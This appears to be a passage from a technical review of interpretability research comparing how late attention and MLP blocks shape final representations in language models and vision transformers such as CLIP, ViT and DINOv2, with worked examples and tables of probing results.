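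Attention seemed mainly to raise the right answer's probability, whereas the full residual stream also showed a strong fall in the wrong answer's probability in later layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues concluded that this fall came from many small contributions by both attention and MLP blocks. They had guessed that late MLPs caused it, but they found no such effect when they patched the MLPs one by one. The strongest MLPs also mostly raised the right answer's probability, and in one direction of patching, two of them slightly raised the wrong answer's probability as well.

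The softmax could produce much of this pattern without any separate suppression. Suppose only two answers are possible and the wrong one leads by 5 logits. A block that lowers the wrong answer's logit by 1 changes that answer's log-probability only from −0.007 to −0.018 but raises the right answer's from −5.01 to −4.02. Measured by log-probability, a block that only suppresses the wrong answer appears to promote the right one.

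The same arithmetic can make suppression appear late. If patching successive layers moves the model from a 5-logit lead for the wrong answer to a 5-logit lead for the right one, the two answers are tied at the halfway point. By then the right answer's log-probability has made 86% of its rise, while the wrong answer's has made only 14% of its fall. It would therefore have been hard to confirm the researchers' guess with a test based on log-probabilities, even if the guess were true. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of 0.308 with 0.131, which uses logit differences. It also doesn't explain why suppression took longer when the right answer was "long" than when it was "short".

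The ranking of the MLPs changed when the researchers patched all 34 token positions at once. Apart from layer 0, where the patch mostly replaces the words of the goal itself, the six strongest MLPs were in layers 8 to 11, 18 and 27, and only layer 27 is a late layer. The earlier MLPs evidently act at other positions, and attention must carry their results to the last token. The strongest attention block was still the one in layer 24.

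### Late MLPs in a choice between investments

The same model used its late MLPs more in a related task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked it to choose between investments such as $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years, sometimes with a stated time horizon. They patched 71 pairs of prompts in both directions. Replacing the layer 24 attention output with the one from the other prompt again had the largest effect, about 0.56. Attention in layer 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 each had roughly half that effect.

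Attention is therefore the stronger block overall, but layers 21 and 24 are only about 60 to 70% of the way through the network. The two most important blocks in the last quarter were MLPs.

The MLPs mattered mainly when the prompts stated a time horizon. Patching MLP outputs raised the entropy of the model's predictions to about 1.4 nats in the 57 pairs where both prompts stated a horizon, but to only about 0.3 nats in the 10 pairs where neither did. Attention had a sharper effect around layers 21 and 22 when the prompts stated no horizon. The researchers suggest that the MLPs process the stated horizon and that attention carries the model's default preference. This evidence is tentative because only ten pairs lacked a horizon. Higher entropy also shows only that a patch made the prediction less certain, not that the MLPs normally write the preference.

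### Changing the form of a sentence

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) conclude that MLPs contribute more than attention to a grammatical task. The task was to transform sentences, such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". The researchers zeroed individual heads and whole MLP blocks in a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters and recorded how far the probability of the correct token fell. MLPs accounted for 65% of the summed effect and attention for 35%.

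These shares cover all layers, so they don't show which block dominates late in the network. Chen and colleagues also report that 38% of the contribution came from layers 24 to 32. If the shares and this 38% divide the same total, attention could account for anywhere from 0 to 35 of those 38 percentage points, which would leave the MLPs with between 8% and 100% of the late contribution. The contribution is also only modestly concentrated in these nine layers, which make up 28% of the network.

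Zeroing a whole MLP but only one head at a time probably also favours the MLPs, since self-repair can hide a single head's importance. Total effects overlap, so the 65% isn't the MLPs' share of the model's output. The result is evidence that the model depends heavily on MLPs in this task, but weaker evidence that late MLPs write the transformed sentence.

Logit lens results give some support to the idea that late layers write the answer. The probability of the correct token stayed near zero until about layer 20 and rose sharply in the last third of the network. Both MLP and attention blocks run in those layers, so the rise could come from either.

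### A stated falsehood against a known fact

Sometimes the prompt supports a different answer from the one the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then end with an unfinished sentence about its location. The model can get "Rome" from the prompt, but "Paris" has to come from training.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) includes a study by Jin, Ortu and others that treats such cases as a competition between mechanisms. They inspected the logits inside the model to trace which answer was becoming more likely, then changed attention to see whether the outcome changed. They found signs of the competition in several parts of the model and identified attention positions that control the strength of particular mechanisms.

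Only attention can bring the false statement to the last token. Weakening the attention that carries it should therefore make the model more likely to answer with the known fact, even if an MLP later turns both candidates into their final logits. So changing attention alone can't show which block writes the winning answer.

### What separates the cases

Part of the disagreement arises because tasks differ in whether the answer must come from the prompt. In the short-term and long-term task, the paired prompts differ only in the words that state the goal. As in causal tracing, only attention can carry that difference to the last token, so patching will attribute at least part of the effect to attention.

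The sign-error study's main result doesn't depend on comparing similar prompts. Direct attribution within a single run also counts the contributions of MLPs like Qwen's stamps, which patching between similar prompts would mostly miss. To get the sign right, the model still has to use earlier text to track which term it has reached, but attention may have fetched that information well before the last few layers.

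The studies also tested different depths. The strongest attention blocks in Qwen3-4B were between 60 and 86% of the way through the network. Agarwal and colleagues chose their main target layers by the direct effects of MLPs, and the heads they removed were in roughly the last tenth of each network. If attention supplied the information for the sign at 70% of depth, their ablations would have missed it. The two results could both be right if attention delivers the information and later MLPs turn it into a large lead for one sign. The addition study in Llama 3 found a similar order, because the model no longer needed attention after the information had reached the last token. No study has tested this account for sign errors.

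Even at a single depth, measuring direct rather than total effect can change the conclusion, as it did for Gemma's late heads on integration errors.

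## Which block builds the final image representation

The class token of a vision transformer begins as a learned vector that is the same for every image. Without attention, the MLPs would turn it into another vector that is also the same for every image, and the classifier would give a cat and a truck the same label. All differences between images must therefore enter the class token through attention. In a language model, the last token begins as a word from the input, so the MLPs at that position can process information about the input even before attention adds any from other tokens.

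This still leaves open which block does most of the late rewriting. Attention could move raw visual features to the class token, where late MLPs turn them into a category. Or MLPs at the patches could compute the category before late attention moves it to the class token.

The class token seems to gather most of its information about the image late in the network. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes linear probes on each layer of the image encoder CLIP ViT-L-14. In the middle layers, the class token held less information about the image's category than an average patch did, and it overtook the patches only in the final layers. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) introduced a design that adds the class token only in a separate final stage. Preventing the class token from attending to itself in that stage lowered accuracy only from 83.44% to 83.31%, so nearly all the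 useful information came from the patches.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector

A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training brings the vectors of an image and its caption close together. The model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class, the text encoder turns a phrase such as "An image of a dog" into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector.

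*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image vector into contributions from individual blocks. With the final normalisation held fixed, these contributions add up as they do in a language model's final representation, except that each is taken at the class token and mapped by a matrix P into the space shared with text. Splitting the attention outputs further by head and source position gives 98,688 vectors in ViT-L-14, where the source positions are 256 patches and the class token.

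They measured direct effects by replacing terms in this sum with their averages over the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while leaving the other terms unchanged. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for three encoders of increasing size. For the last column, the researchers also averaged what the attention blocks copied from the class token to itself.

| Encoder | Intact | All MLP terms averaged | MLP terms and class token's attention to itself averaged |
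|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

Averaging the direct contributions of every MLP lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The researchers then averaged the attention terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply.

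Gandelsman and colleagues also tested how well ViT-L-14 works when only the 64 heads in those four layers can vary between images. They replaced all MLP terms and all earlier attention terms with their averages, and restricted each remaining head to 60 directions that matched text descriptions. Accuracy was still 72.77%. This is good evidence that the late heads supply almost everything that distinguishes one image from another. It is weaker evidence that the text descriptions capture what the heads write, because each head in this model can write in only 64 dimensions, so 60 directions hardly restrict it.

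Some of these heads had recognisable roles, such as counting objects or responding to shapes, colours or places. The researchers used these roles to reduce errors on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. Averaging the contributions of location heads in ViT-L-14 raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five random sets of ten heads reached 57.7%. In ViT-H-14, the gain was much smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

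Later studies have used the same decomposition for other purposes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to all 384 heads of ViT-L-14. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the vector each patch contributes to the class token as a description of that part of the image.

### What the decomposition leaves out

Mean ablation does not count constant contributions, so late MLPs could add long vectors to the class token and still score almost zero if those vectors were nearly the same for every image. The same group later described the direct effects of CLIP's MLPs as close to constant.

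Gandelsman and colleagues made a larger, deliberate omission by measuring only direct effects, and they listed the missing indirect effects as a limitation. Their sum contains only vectors written at the class token, so it leaves out MLP outputs at the patches, which make up 256 of the 257 positions in ViT-L-14. If an MLP produces a "dog" feature at a patch and a head in the next layer copies it to the class token, the sum attributes the feature entirely to the head. The result shows that late attention writes most of what distinguishes one final image vector from another, but not that late attention computes that content.

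### How MLP neurons act through later attention

A year later, the group measured part of the missing contribution in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024). They traced each MLP neuron's output through the later attention blocks to the image vector and called this indirect contribution the neuron's second-order effect.

Let pᵢ be the neuron's activation at position i and w its output vector. Suppose a head in a later layer gives position i the weight αᵢ when it writes to the class token, and Wʰ is that head's matrix. Ignoring the normalisations, which the researchers included in their experiments, the neuron's second-order effect is

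Σ (pᵢ αᵢ) (w Wʰ P)

The sum runs over all positions and over all heads in later layers. The first bracket changes with the image, while the second depends only on the model's weights.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at one patch and 0 everywhere else. One later head gives that patch a weight of 0.2 and turns the neuron's output vector into (1, 0) in the shared space. Another gives it a weight of 0.5 and turns the vector into (0.4, 0.2). The second-order effect is

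3 × 0.2 × (1, 0) + 3 × 0.5 × (0.4, 0.2) = (1.2, 0.3)

The neuron's direct effect is zero, because it wrote nothing at the class token.

The researchers tested OpenAI's ViT-B-32, a 12-layer CLIP encoder. One layer at a time, they replaced the second-order effects of all neurons with their average. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0), just before the attention blocks with the largest direct effects, in layers 9 to 11. The late MLPs therefore matter in CLIP, but mainly through the attention blocks that follow them. Most of this influence probably comes from the patch tokens, since the earlier study found that the class token's attention to itself contributed little.

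Averaging the second-order effects of layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. When the researchers instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the rest of the network recompute, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the smaller loss to self-repair. The drop to 29.6% may also overstate the neurons' net contribution. If later MLPs normally cancel part of what layer 9 writes, removing only the second-order effects leaves that cancellation in place after the output it offsets is gone.

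Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images. On the rest, the researchers could replace the effect with its average and lose little accuracy. When the effect was significant, it pushed the image vector mostly along one direction, which could combine unrelated concepts such as yachts and convertible cars.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these mixtures to design misleading images. They looked for words that the neurons associated with the wrong class, then had an image generator include those things in a picture of the right class. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 images fooled the classifier, compared with 6.3 when they chose words based on the effects of ablating neurons with recomputation and 0.3 when they used random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, only 5 to 8 images per 100 fooled it, but this was still more than with any of the alternatives.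 These results support the claim that the measured directions affect CLIP's decisions.

The size of second-order effects varies between models. In ViT-L-14, the largest drop in accuracy was smaller, and the effects were spread over more layers. The method also holds attention weights fixed, so it misses neurons that change where a later head attends. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) also argues that adding up a neuron's effects through all heads mixes paths that may carry different concepts. In the example above, the two heads turned the same neuron output into different directions, and the total hides that difference.

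### How image classifiers build a category

Unlike CLIP, which learns from captions, many vision transformers learn directly from labels. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) studied seven of these in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They used a version of the logit lens, applying each model's classifier to the intermediate vectors of the class token and the patches, and to the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

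One study measured how often each block's output gave the correct class a higher logit than the block's input did. Attention did better than chance in at least some layers of every model, especially at the class token. MLPs did better than chance only around the second-to-last layer and scored below chance elsewhere.

The researchers also checked how often the residual stream's top class after a layer matched the top class of the attention or MLP output. Attention's influence peaked in the last layer. In the 12-layer models with a class token, the MLPs' influence peaked in layer 11. This is consistent with the MLPs in layer 11 writing category information at the patches and the attention block in layer 12 moving it to the class token. The order is similar in CLIP, where the neurons with the largest second-order effects come just before the attention blocks with the largest direct effects.

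The MLPs' weights also suggest that they help form categories. Vilas and colleagues compared the output vectors stored in each block with the classifier's vector for each class, and found the closest matches in late MLPs. For example, the output vector of one neuron in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 closely matched the class vectors for rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls. Attention blocks had weaker matches, but their category-related updates reached more tokens.

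The researchers didn't remove the late MLPs, so these measurements don't show how much the prediction depends on either block. In the intact ViT-B/32, 60.73% of patches gave the correct class the highest logit after the last layer. That percentage stayed the same when the researchers blocked attention between the patches and the class token, but fell to 0.12% when they prevented patches from attending to one another. MLPs therefore can't produce the category at the patches without attention, even though the patches, unlike the class token, contain image content from the start.

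*Pruning by Block Benefit* (2025) separates the class token from the patches more clearly by measuring how much each block reduces the classification loss at both. At the class token, attention nearly always reduced the loss, while MLPs had almost no benefit. At the patches, MLPs reduced the loss more than attention did. But the benefit of both blocks there declined in deeper layers, so these results don't imply that the last MLPs do most of the rewriting of the patches.

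### Whether late layers dominate in other models

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the decomposition of CLIP to other architectures. Their program works backwards from the final representation, splitting every linear operation into a sum and stopping when it reaches a nonlinear one. It can therefore decompose models such as Swin and MaxViT, which merge or pool image positions partway through the network.

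Researchers replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with averages, starting from the last layer. Replacing the last few layers quickly reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero in CLIP and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT lost accuracy more gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were replaced. Replacing the last four layers of MaxViT had little effect.

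Direct effects are concentrated in CLIP's last few layers but are more widely spread in some other models. Balasubramanian and colleagues point to the training data, because all four models with a gradual decline were trained on ImageNet. One of them, DINO, was trained without labels, which suggests that the labels aren't the cause. The six models also differ in other ways, including size and architecture. The experiment removed attention and MLP contributions together, so it doesn't show whether attention supplies most of the direct effect outside CLIP.

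### Deleting blocks from vision transformers

Other studies measured total effects by deleting blocks. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that deleting any single attention or MLP block after the first layer did not greatly reduce accuracy. Deleting several attention blocks reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number of MLP blocks.

He and colleagues found the reverse in language models, where deleting MLPs usually hurt performance more than deleting attention blocks. The vision result is more striking because an MLP in a standard vision transformer has about twice as many parameters as an attention block. A likely explanation is that the class token gets all its image content through attention.

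Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, omitted one attention block at a time from ViT-B. Accuracy fell most when they omitted the first or the last. They suggest that the last block matters because the classifier reads the output of the final layer. The last block is also the last place where information can move from the patches to the class token. The drop in accuracy from omitting the first block shows that a block can be important without writing the final representation directly, since patches may need to exchange information early. The study did not omit single MLPs from ViT-B, so it can't show whether the last attention block matters more than the last MLP.

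Kim and colleagues also removed each attention output from the input of the MLP in the same layer, but kept it in the residual stream for later layers. Accuracy fell, but much less than when they removed attention altogether. The MLPs in ViT-B can therefore work largely from the attention outputs of earlier layers. Removing all attention is a less informative comparison, because it leaves the class token with no information about the image.

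Attention between patches may be easier to replace than these deletions suggest. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes replacing attention in DINOv2 with MLPs that process each patch separately, without much loss in performance. In most layers, the original attention was sparse and focused on nearby patches. Some step must still combine the patches to represent the whole image. The replacement MLPs were also trained for the job, so the result doesn't show what DINOv2's own MLPs do.

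### Late heads that make CLIP worse

Late attention can also add content that harms the final representation. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed heads in CLIP image encoders and tested how well the models matched images with captions. To suppress a head, they multiplied its attention weights on patches by 0.1, then rescaled all its weights to sum to 1, which shifted attention to the class token.

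In a Chinese version of CLIP with 12 layers and 144 heads, suppressing one head raised average recall on a validation set from 79.9% to 81.1%. The five most harmful heads were all in the last three layers. Suppressing every head that had been harmful on its own raised recall to 82.5% on the validation set and from 81.1% to 82.6% on separate test images.

The researchers then used a search algorithm to choose combinations of heads. In the standard CLIP ViT-B, the share of captions for which the right image ranked first rose from 38.8% to 41.3% on the COCO dataset, and the larger models improved too. But the gains depended on the type of image, so a head is harmful only for particular uses. On another dataset, the same measure rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images and fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for other images.

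This method doesn't fully remove a head. If the class token receives half of a head's attention, suppression reduces the patches' share from 50% to 9%. If the class token receives only 2%, the patches' share falls from 98% to 83%, so the head still collects most of its content from them. Suppression also applies to attention at the patches, and later blocks recompute their outputs. The improved scores show that late heads influence the image vector, but they can't be compared with the loss from averaging those heads' direct effects.

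Attention heads can also collect the wrong information by attending to uninformative positions. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* describes patches in CLIP ViT-L-14 that draw attention away from useful image features. Masking these patches in the final layers raised the strictest retrieval score on COCO from 35.3% to 37.5%, so the output of late attention depends partly on which positions it excludes.

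### Models that read from the patches

The class token's dependence on attention explains much of the result for CLIP, so models with a different readout are a useful test of that explanation. If a classifier averages the patches after the last layer, the last MLP's output at every patch contributes directly to the final representation. One of the seven models that Vilas and colleagues studied works this way, and it was the only one in which the MLPs had their greatest influence in the last layer.

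The final MLP can affect the classification at the patches only in this variant. In the other models it can still do so at the class token, although the researchers suggest that it can't affect the classification at all. The comparison is the clearest sign that the readout helps determine which late block appears to matter, but it rests on one model and a measure of matching predictions.

DINOv2's standard classifier receives both the class token and the average of the patches (*The Explainability Illusion*, 2026). New classifiers that used only the class token came within one percentage point of the original accuracy in every DINOv2 model tested. By the last layer, the class token therefore contains nearly all the information the classifier needs, even though the last MLPs can also affect the output through the patch average.

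Newer DINO models also have registers, extra tokens that start with the same learned vectors for every image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that 30.6% of the class token's attention went to registers in the base-sized DINOv3 model, and 25.6% in a DINOv2 model with registers. Late attention in these models thus takes much of its input from tokens that could get image content only through earlier attention.

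Setting the registers to zero lowered classification accuracy by 36.5 percentage points in DINOv3 and 19.3 in DINOv2. According to the paper's title, zero ablation overstates how much the models depend on what the registers contain. The experiment ablates tokens rather than blocks, so it can't measure how much attention and MLPs each contribute.

SigLIP 2 has no class token. According to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), a learned query instead attends to the patches after the last encoder layer and combines them into the image vector. The last MLP at every patch can therefore affect the output, but only through this final attention step. Whether attention or an MLP comes last depends on whether the pooling step counts as one of the late layers.

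## How useful late expansion states are as representations

Late layers prepare a representation for one readout, such as the next token or an image label. People also use a model's internal vectors for other tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment or telling aircraft apart. Linear probes trained for these tasks at successive points in a network show which properties become easier or harder to read as attention and MLP blocks rewrite the representation.

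### Better features before the last layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, with average improvements of 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective. The same pattern appeared in Mamba, a language model that has neither attention nor separate MLP blocks, so the pattern can't depend on something specific to either block.

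Specialising in next-token prediction could hide differences in meaning between sentences. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger and a sentence about an operation, which can both reach a point where the next word is probably "done". The final representation only has to support that prediction, so the two vectors may be close even though the sentences have little else in common. According to *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the layers that best describe the input and those that best predict the next token move further apart as models get better at prediction.

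Late layers consistently score below the best layer, but the loss can be moderate. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. They subtracted each probe's score on shuffled labels from its score on the real ones, to remove whatever a probe can achieve on arbitrary labels. The last layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the five models that generate text, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in fewer than 1% of cases. Even so, scores in that last fifth were on average only 0.07 below the best, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

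The last layers of vision transformers appear to fit the data and task of the most recent training, whether or not that training involves predicting a sequence. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the last layer in four of five vision transformers. The exception, AIM, learns to predict image patches in order, much as a language model predicts tokens, so they concluded that this kind of training causes accuracy to decline in the late layers. But Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, point out that these models had seen ImageNet in training. They probed one 86-million-parameter ViT on 11 other datasets, including noisy photographs, clip art and sketches. The more the images seemed to differ from the training data, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After they trained the model further on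 each dataset, accuracy again rose all the way to the last layer.

### Eight points in every layer

These comparisons treat each layer as a single step. Later in 2026, Odonnat and colleagues trained 144,000 probes to also compare points within each layer. Their vision experiments cover 18 image datasets and 15 models from the ViT, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 families, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. For each of the 270 model-dataset pairs, they looked for the layer and the point within it that gave the highest accuracy.

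| Point in the layer | Share of pairs in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention | 6.3% |
| Attention output | 7.4% |
| Stream after attention | 3.7% |
| Normalised input to the MLP | 9.3% |
| W₁x, before the nonlinearity | 0.4% |
| Expansion state | 64.8% |
| MLP output | 2.2% |
| Stream after the MLP | 5.9% |

The best expansion state was usually in the second half of the network, and most often in the last layer. The researchers therefore tested always probing the last layer's expansion state instead of the final residual stream. This improved accuracy in 63.7% of pairs. The gain was more reliable on drawings, paintings, wildlife-camera pictures and other images unlike typical training photographs. On seven datasets of such images, the 307-million-parameter models did better with the expansion state in 89.3% of comparisons, by 1.8 percentage points on average.

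Odonnat and colleagues also report that the rule recovers 41.9% of the gain available from the best layer and point, compared with 31.9% for choosing the best layer of the residual stream and 78.1% for choosing the best layer's expansion state. The 41.9% is an average of the share recovered in each pair, and it makes the rule look stronger than the accuracies do. Over all 15 models, the rule gains about 0.3 points out of a possible 2.2, or roughly one eighth.

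Most of the difference comes from the smallest ViT, where the last expansion state did worse than the final stream on all 18 datasets, by 6.6 points on average. Without that model, the rule gains about 0.8 points out of 2.1. It also lowered average accuracy in three of the four DINOv3 models, including the largest. The smallest ViT's useful expansion states are in earlier layers. The earlier study of a single ViT found the same pattern in its 86-million-parameter model. On strongly shifted data, the expansion state was the best point in the middle layers, then declined sharply towards the end.

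The researchers chose both the best points and the simple rule after seeing test accuracy, so the gains might be smaller on new datasets. This selection is unlikely to explain why one of the eight points was best almost two thirds of the time.

### From the expansion state back to the stream

Since the MLP output is W₂ times the expansion state, a linear probe that can read a property from the output has a counterpart that reads it from the expansion state. If the first probe has weights v and the expansion state is s, then

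v·(W₂s) = (W₂ᵀv)·s

The reverse need not hold, because W₂ maps many different expansion states to the same output. Adding that output to the residual stream can hide more of the information in the expansion state.

The earlier example of two yes-or-no properties shows both effects. Suppose the stream contains the properties as x and y, each 0 or 1, and the expansion state is (x, y, s), where s = ReLU(x + y − 1). A linear probe can't tell from (x, y) whether exactly one property holds, but it can from the expansion state, because x + y − 2s is 1 when exactly one holds and 0 otherwise. Now suppose W₂ ignores the first two entries and either adds s to both coordinates of the stream or subtracts it from both.

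| x, y | s | Stream after adding s | Stream after subtracting s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

After the addition, the four cases still have different vectors, so the answer is present, but a linear probe cannot recover it because no straight line separates the two middle rows from the others. After the subtraction, the sum of the coordinates gives the answer, but "neither" and "both" have become the same vector. The same expansion state can therefore lead to opposite results depending on what W₂ writes.

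In the single-ViT study, the MLP output was the worst point to probe on 8 of the 11 datasets, even with each point probed at its best layer. It scored below the attention output on all 11, by 3.3 points on average. The probes read the class token, which gets its image content through attention, so they may favour the attention output. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the wide state separates features and that W₂ compresses them again. They also mention the view of MLPs as memories, in which the expansion state describes the input while the output reflects only a distribution over tokens.

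The fairest way to judge an MLP's update is to compare the stream immediately before and after it. In the same results, the best stream after attention scored higher than the best stream after the MLP on 10 of the 11 datasets, but by only 0.4 points on average. MLP updates therefore made little difference to how well a probe could read the categories. These scores are the best across all layers, so they don't isolate the effect of the last MLPs.

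In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view of the expansion state without probes. They generated images that strongly activate one feature at a time. Images for the expansion state showed recognisable textures and objects, while those for the keys, queries and values of attention were mostly noise-like patterns. In ViT-B/16, the expansion state has 3,072 entries, compared with 768 in the stream. Ghiasi and colleagues proposed that the model keeps features relatively separate in the wide state and jumbles them when it compresses them. However, their evidence concerns single coordinates, and a linear probe can combine coordinates, so features that look jumbled in the images may still be readable.

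Late attention also removes information. Ghiasi and colleagues found that features in most layers of the same model follow the outline of an object, but in the last layer they are active almost uniformly across the image. When the researchers applied the classifier to one patch at a time, it was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% using the class token. So each patch in the last layer describes the whole image more than its own part of it. Only attention can spread information between patches, so the loss of location must depend on late attention, and W₂ can't cause it alone.

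### Does width explain the result?

The expansion state is wider than the residual stream, so a linear probe on it has more weights, which could raise the probe's accuracy even if the MLP has computed nothing especially useful. Odonnat and colleagues tested this in an appendix by probing W₁x, the vector just before the nonlinearity, which is as wide as the expansion state. The table shows average accuracy over the 18 datasets for the last layer of the 307-million-parameter model in each family.

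| Model | Final residual stream | W₁x | Expansion state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

The vector before the nonlinearity is wider than the stream but did worse in all four models, so width alone can't explain the gain. The smallest ViT also supports this, since its last expansion state is four times as wide as its stream and did much worse.

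But W₁x is a weak control for width. It is a linear function of the MLP's normalised input, so it varies along no more independent directions than that input does, however many entries it has. A linear probe gains nothing from W₁x that it couldn't get from the input itself. The nonlinearity makes the extra width usable, and can do so even with random weights. *RanPAC* (2023) describes randomly projecting a pretrained model's features into a wider space, then applying a nonlinear function, to make classes easier to separate with a linear classifier.

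A stronger control would replace the trained W₁ with a random matrix of the same size and keep the nonlinearity. If probes on the resulting state did as well, the gain would come from wide nonlinear features in general, not from anything the MLP had learned. Odonnat and colleagues don't report this test, so it remains partly unclear whether width explains the gain in vision models.

Averaging over patches may also favour the expansion state, because that state preserves differences between patches that averaging removes from the stream. Suppose one image has values of 2 and −2 at two patches along a neuron's input direction, and another has 0 at both. Both average to 0, so a probe on the averaged input can't tell the images apart. ReLU turns the first image's values into 2 and 0 and leaves the second's at 0, so the averages become 1 and 0 and a probe can separate them. This can't be the whole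 explanation either, because the single-ViT study probed the class token without averaging, and the expansion state was still the best point on 7 of its 11 datasets.

### A different result in language models

The language part of the larger study covers nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The expansion state was not the best point to take representations from in any of these models. In eight, the best point was the normalised input to the MLP, about 50 to 70% of the way through the model. In the ninth, Gemma 3 4B, it was W₁x, which is a linear function of that input.

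Odonnat and colleagues therefore recommend the normalised MLP input at 60% of depth. It was more accurate than the final residual stream in every model, by 2.44 points on average, and recovered 86% of the possible gain. Width can't explain the improvement, because the normalised input is as wide as the stream.

Using the residual stream at 60% of depth instead of the final one, at the same point within the layer, gained only about 0.5 points on average. Scores rose on some kinds of task and fell on others. The following are the average changes from the final stream, in percentage points, for the 24 tasks grouped by type.

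| Tasks | Residual stream at 60% of depth | Normalised MLP input at 60% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (8 tasks) | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Topic (10 tasks) | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Other (6 tasks) | −1.1 | +0.5 |

The layers after 60% of depth made sentiment harder to read from the stream and topic slightly easier. This is plausible for models that predict words, since knowing a text's topic helps a great deal in predicting its next words. "Late layers lose features" is therefore too simple a description.

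Normalisation adds no information, so the further improvement from the normalised input needs another explanation. Normalisation rescales each token's vector and applies a learned gain to each coordinate, and both can help a probe on averaged vectors. If one token's vector has a length of 100 and another's has a length of 1, the first determines almost the whole average. After normalisation, the two count about equally. The learned gain changes which coordinates are large, and a probe with a penalty on large weights makes little use of small coordinates. In the vision experiments, the researchers standardised every coordinate before training the probe, which would cancel the effect of the learned gain.

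The residual stream after attention, which is the same vector before normalisation, was not the best point in any language model. The result therefore probably reflects scale, and it doesn't show that attention writes better features than the MLP.

The different training protocols may help explain why expansion states did well in vision but not in language. The language probes had only 8 to 16 training examples per label, while most of the vision probes had thousands of images in total. With so few examples, a probe on the 14,336 entries of Llama 3.1 8B's expansion state could easily fit chance patterns in the training set, which would make width a disadvantage. Nobody has tested this by giving vision and language probes the same number of examples.

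In the middle layers of the models that *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) examined, probes for a word's dictionary form were much less accurate on attention outputs (roughly 0.2 to 0.4) than on the residual stream (roughly 0.6 to 0.9). The paper suggests that attention mainly gathers context, while the stream, including what MLPs add, preserves the word itself. But the stream starts as the token's embedding, which already identifies the word, so the comparison doesn't show that MLPs in particular help preserve it.

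### Hidden, lost or unused

Attention value vectors provide evidence that late layers hide some information without destroying it. A head computes its value vectors by multiplying the normalised residual stream by W_V, before it mixes information across positions. Zhang and colleagues split long documents in two and tried to match each first part with its second part, using vectors averaged over all tokens. Matching improved steadily with depth when they used value vectors. The residual stream gave better matches only in the earliest layers, after which its performance declined quickly and recovered only partly.

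Because W_V is linear, a linear probe can recover from the normalised stream anything it can recover from the values. The late stream must therefore still contain what the documents have in common. Comparing whole vectors misses it, presumably because other content, such as features for the next token, dominates the distances. W_V selects a smaller part of the stream in which that other content matters less. In Qwen3 8B, the values gave good results on sentence tasks with only 1,024 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the stream, so better features don't require more width.

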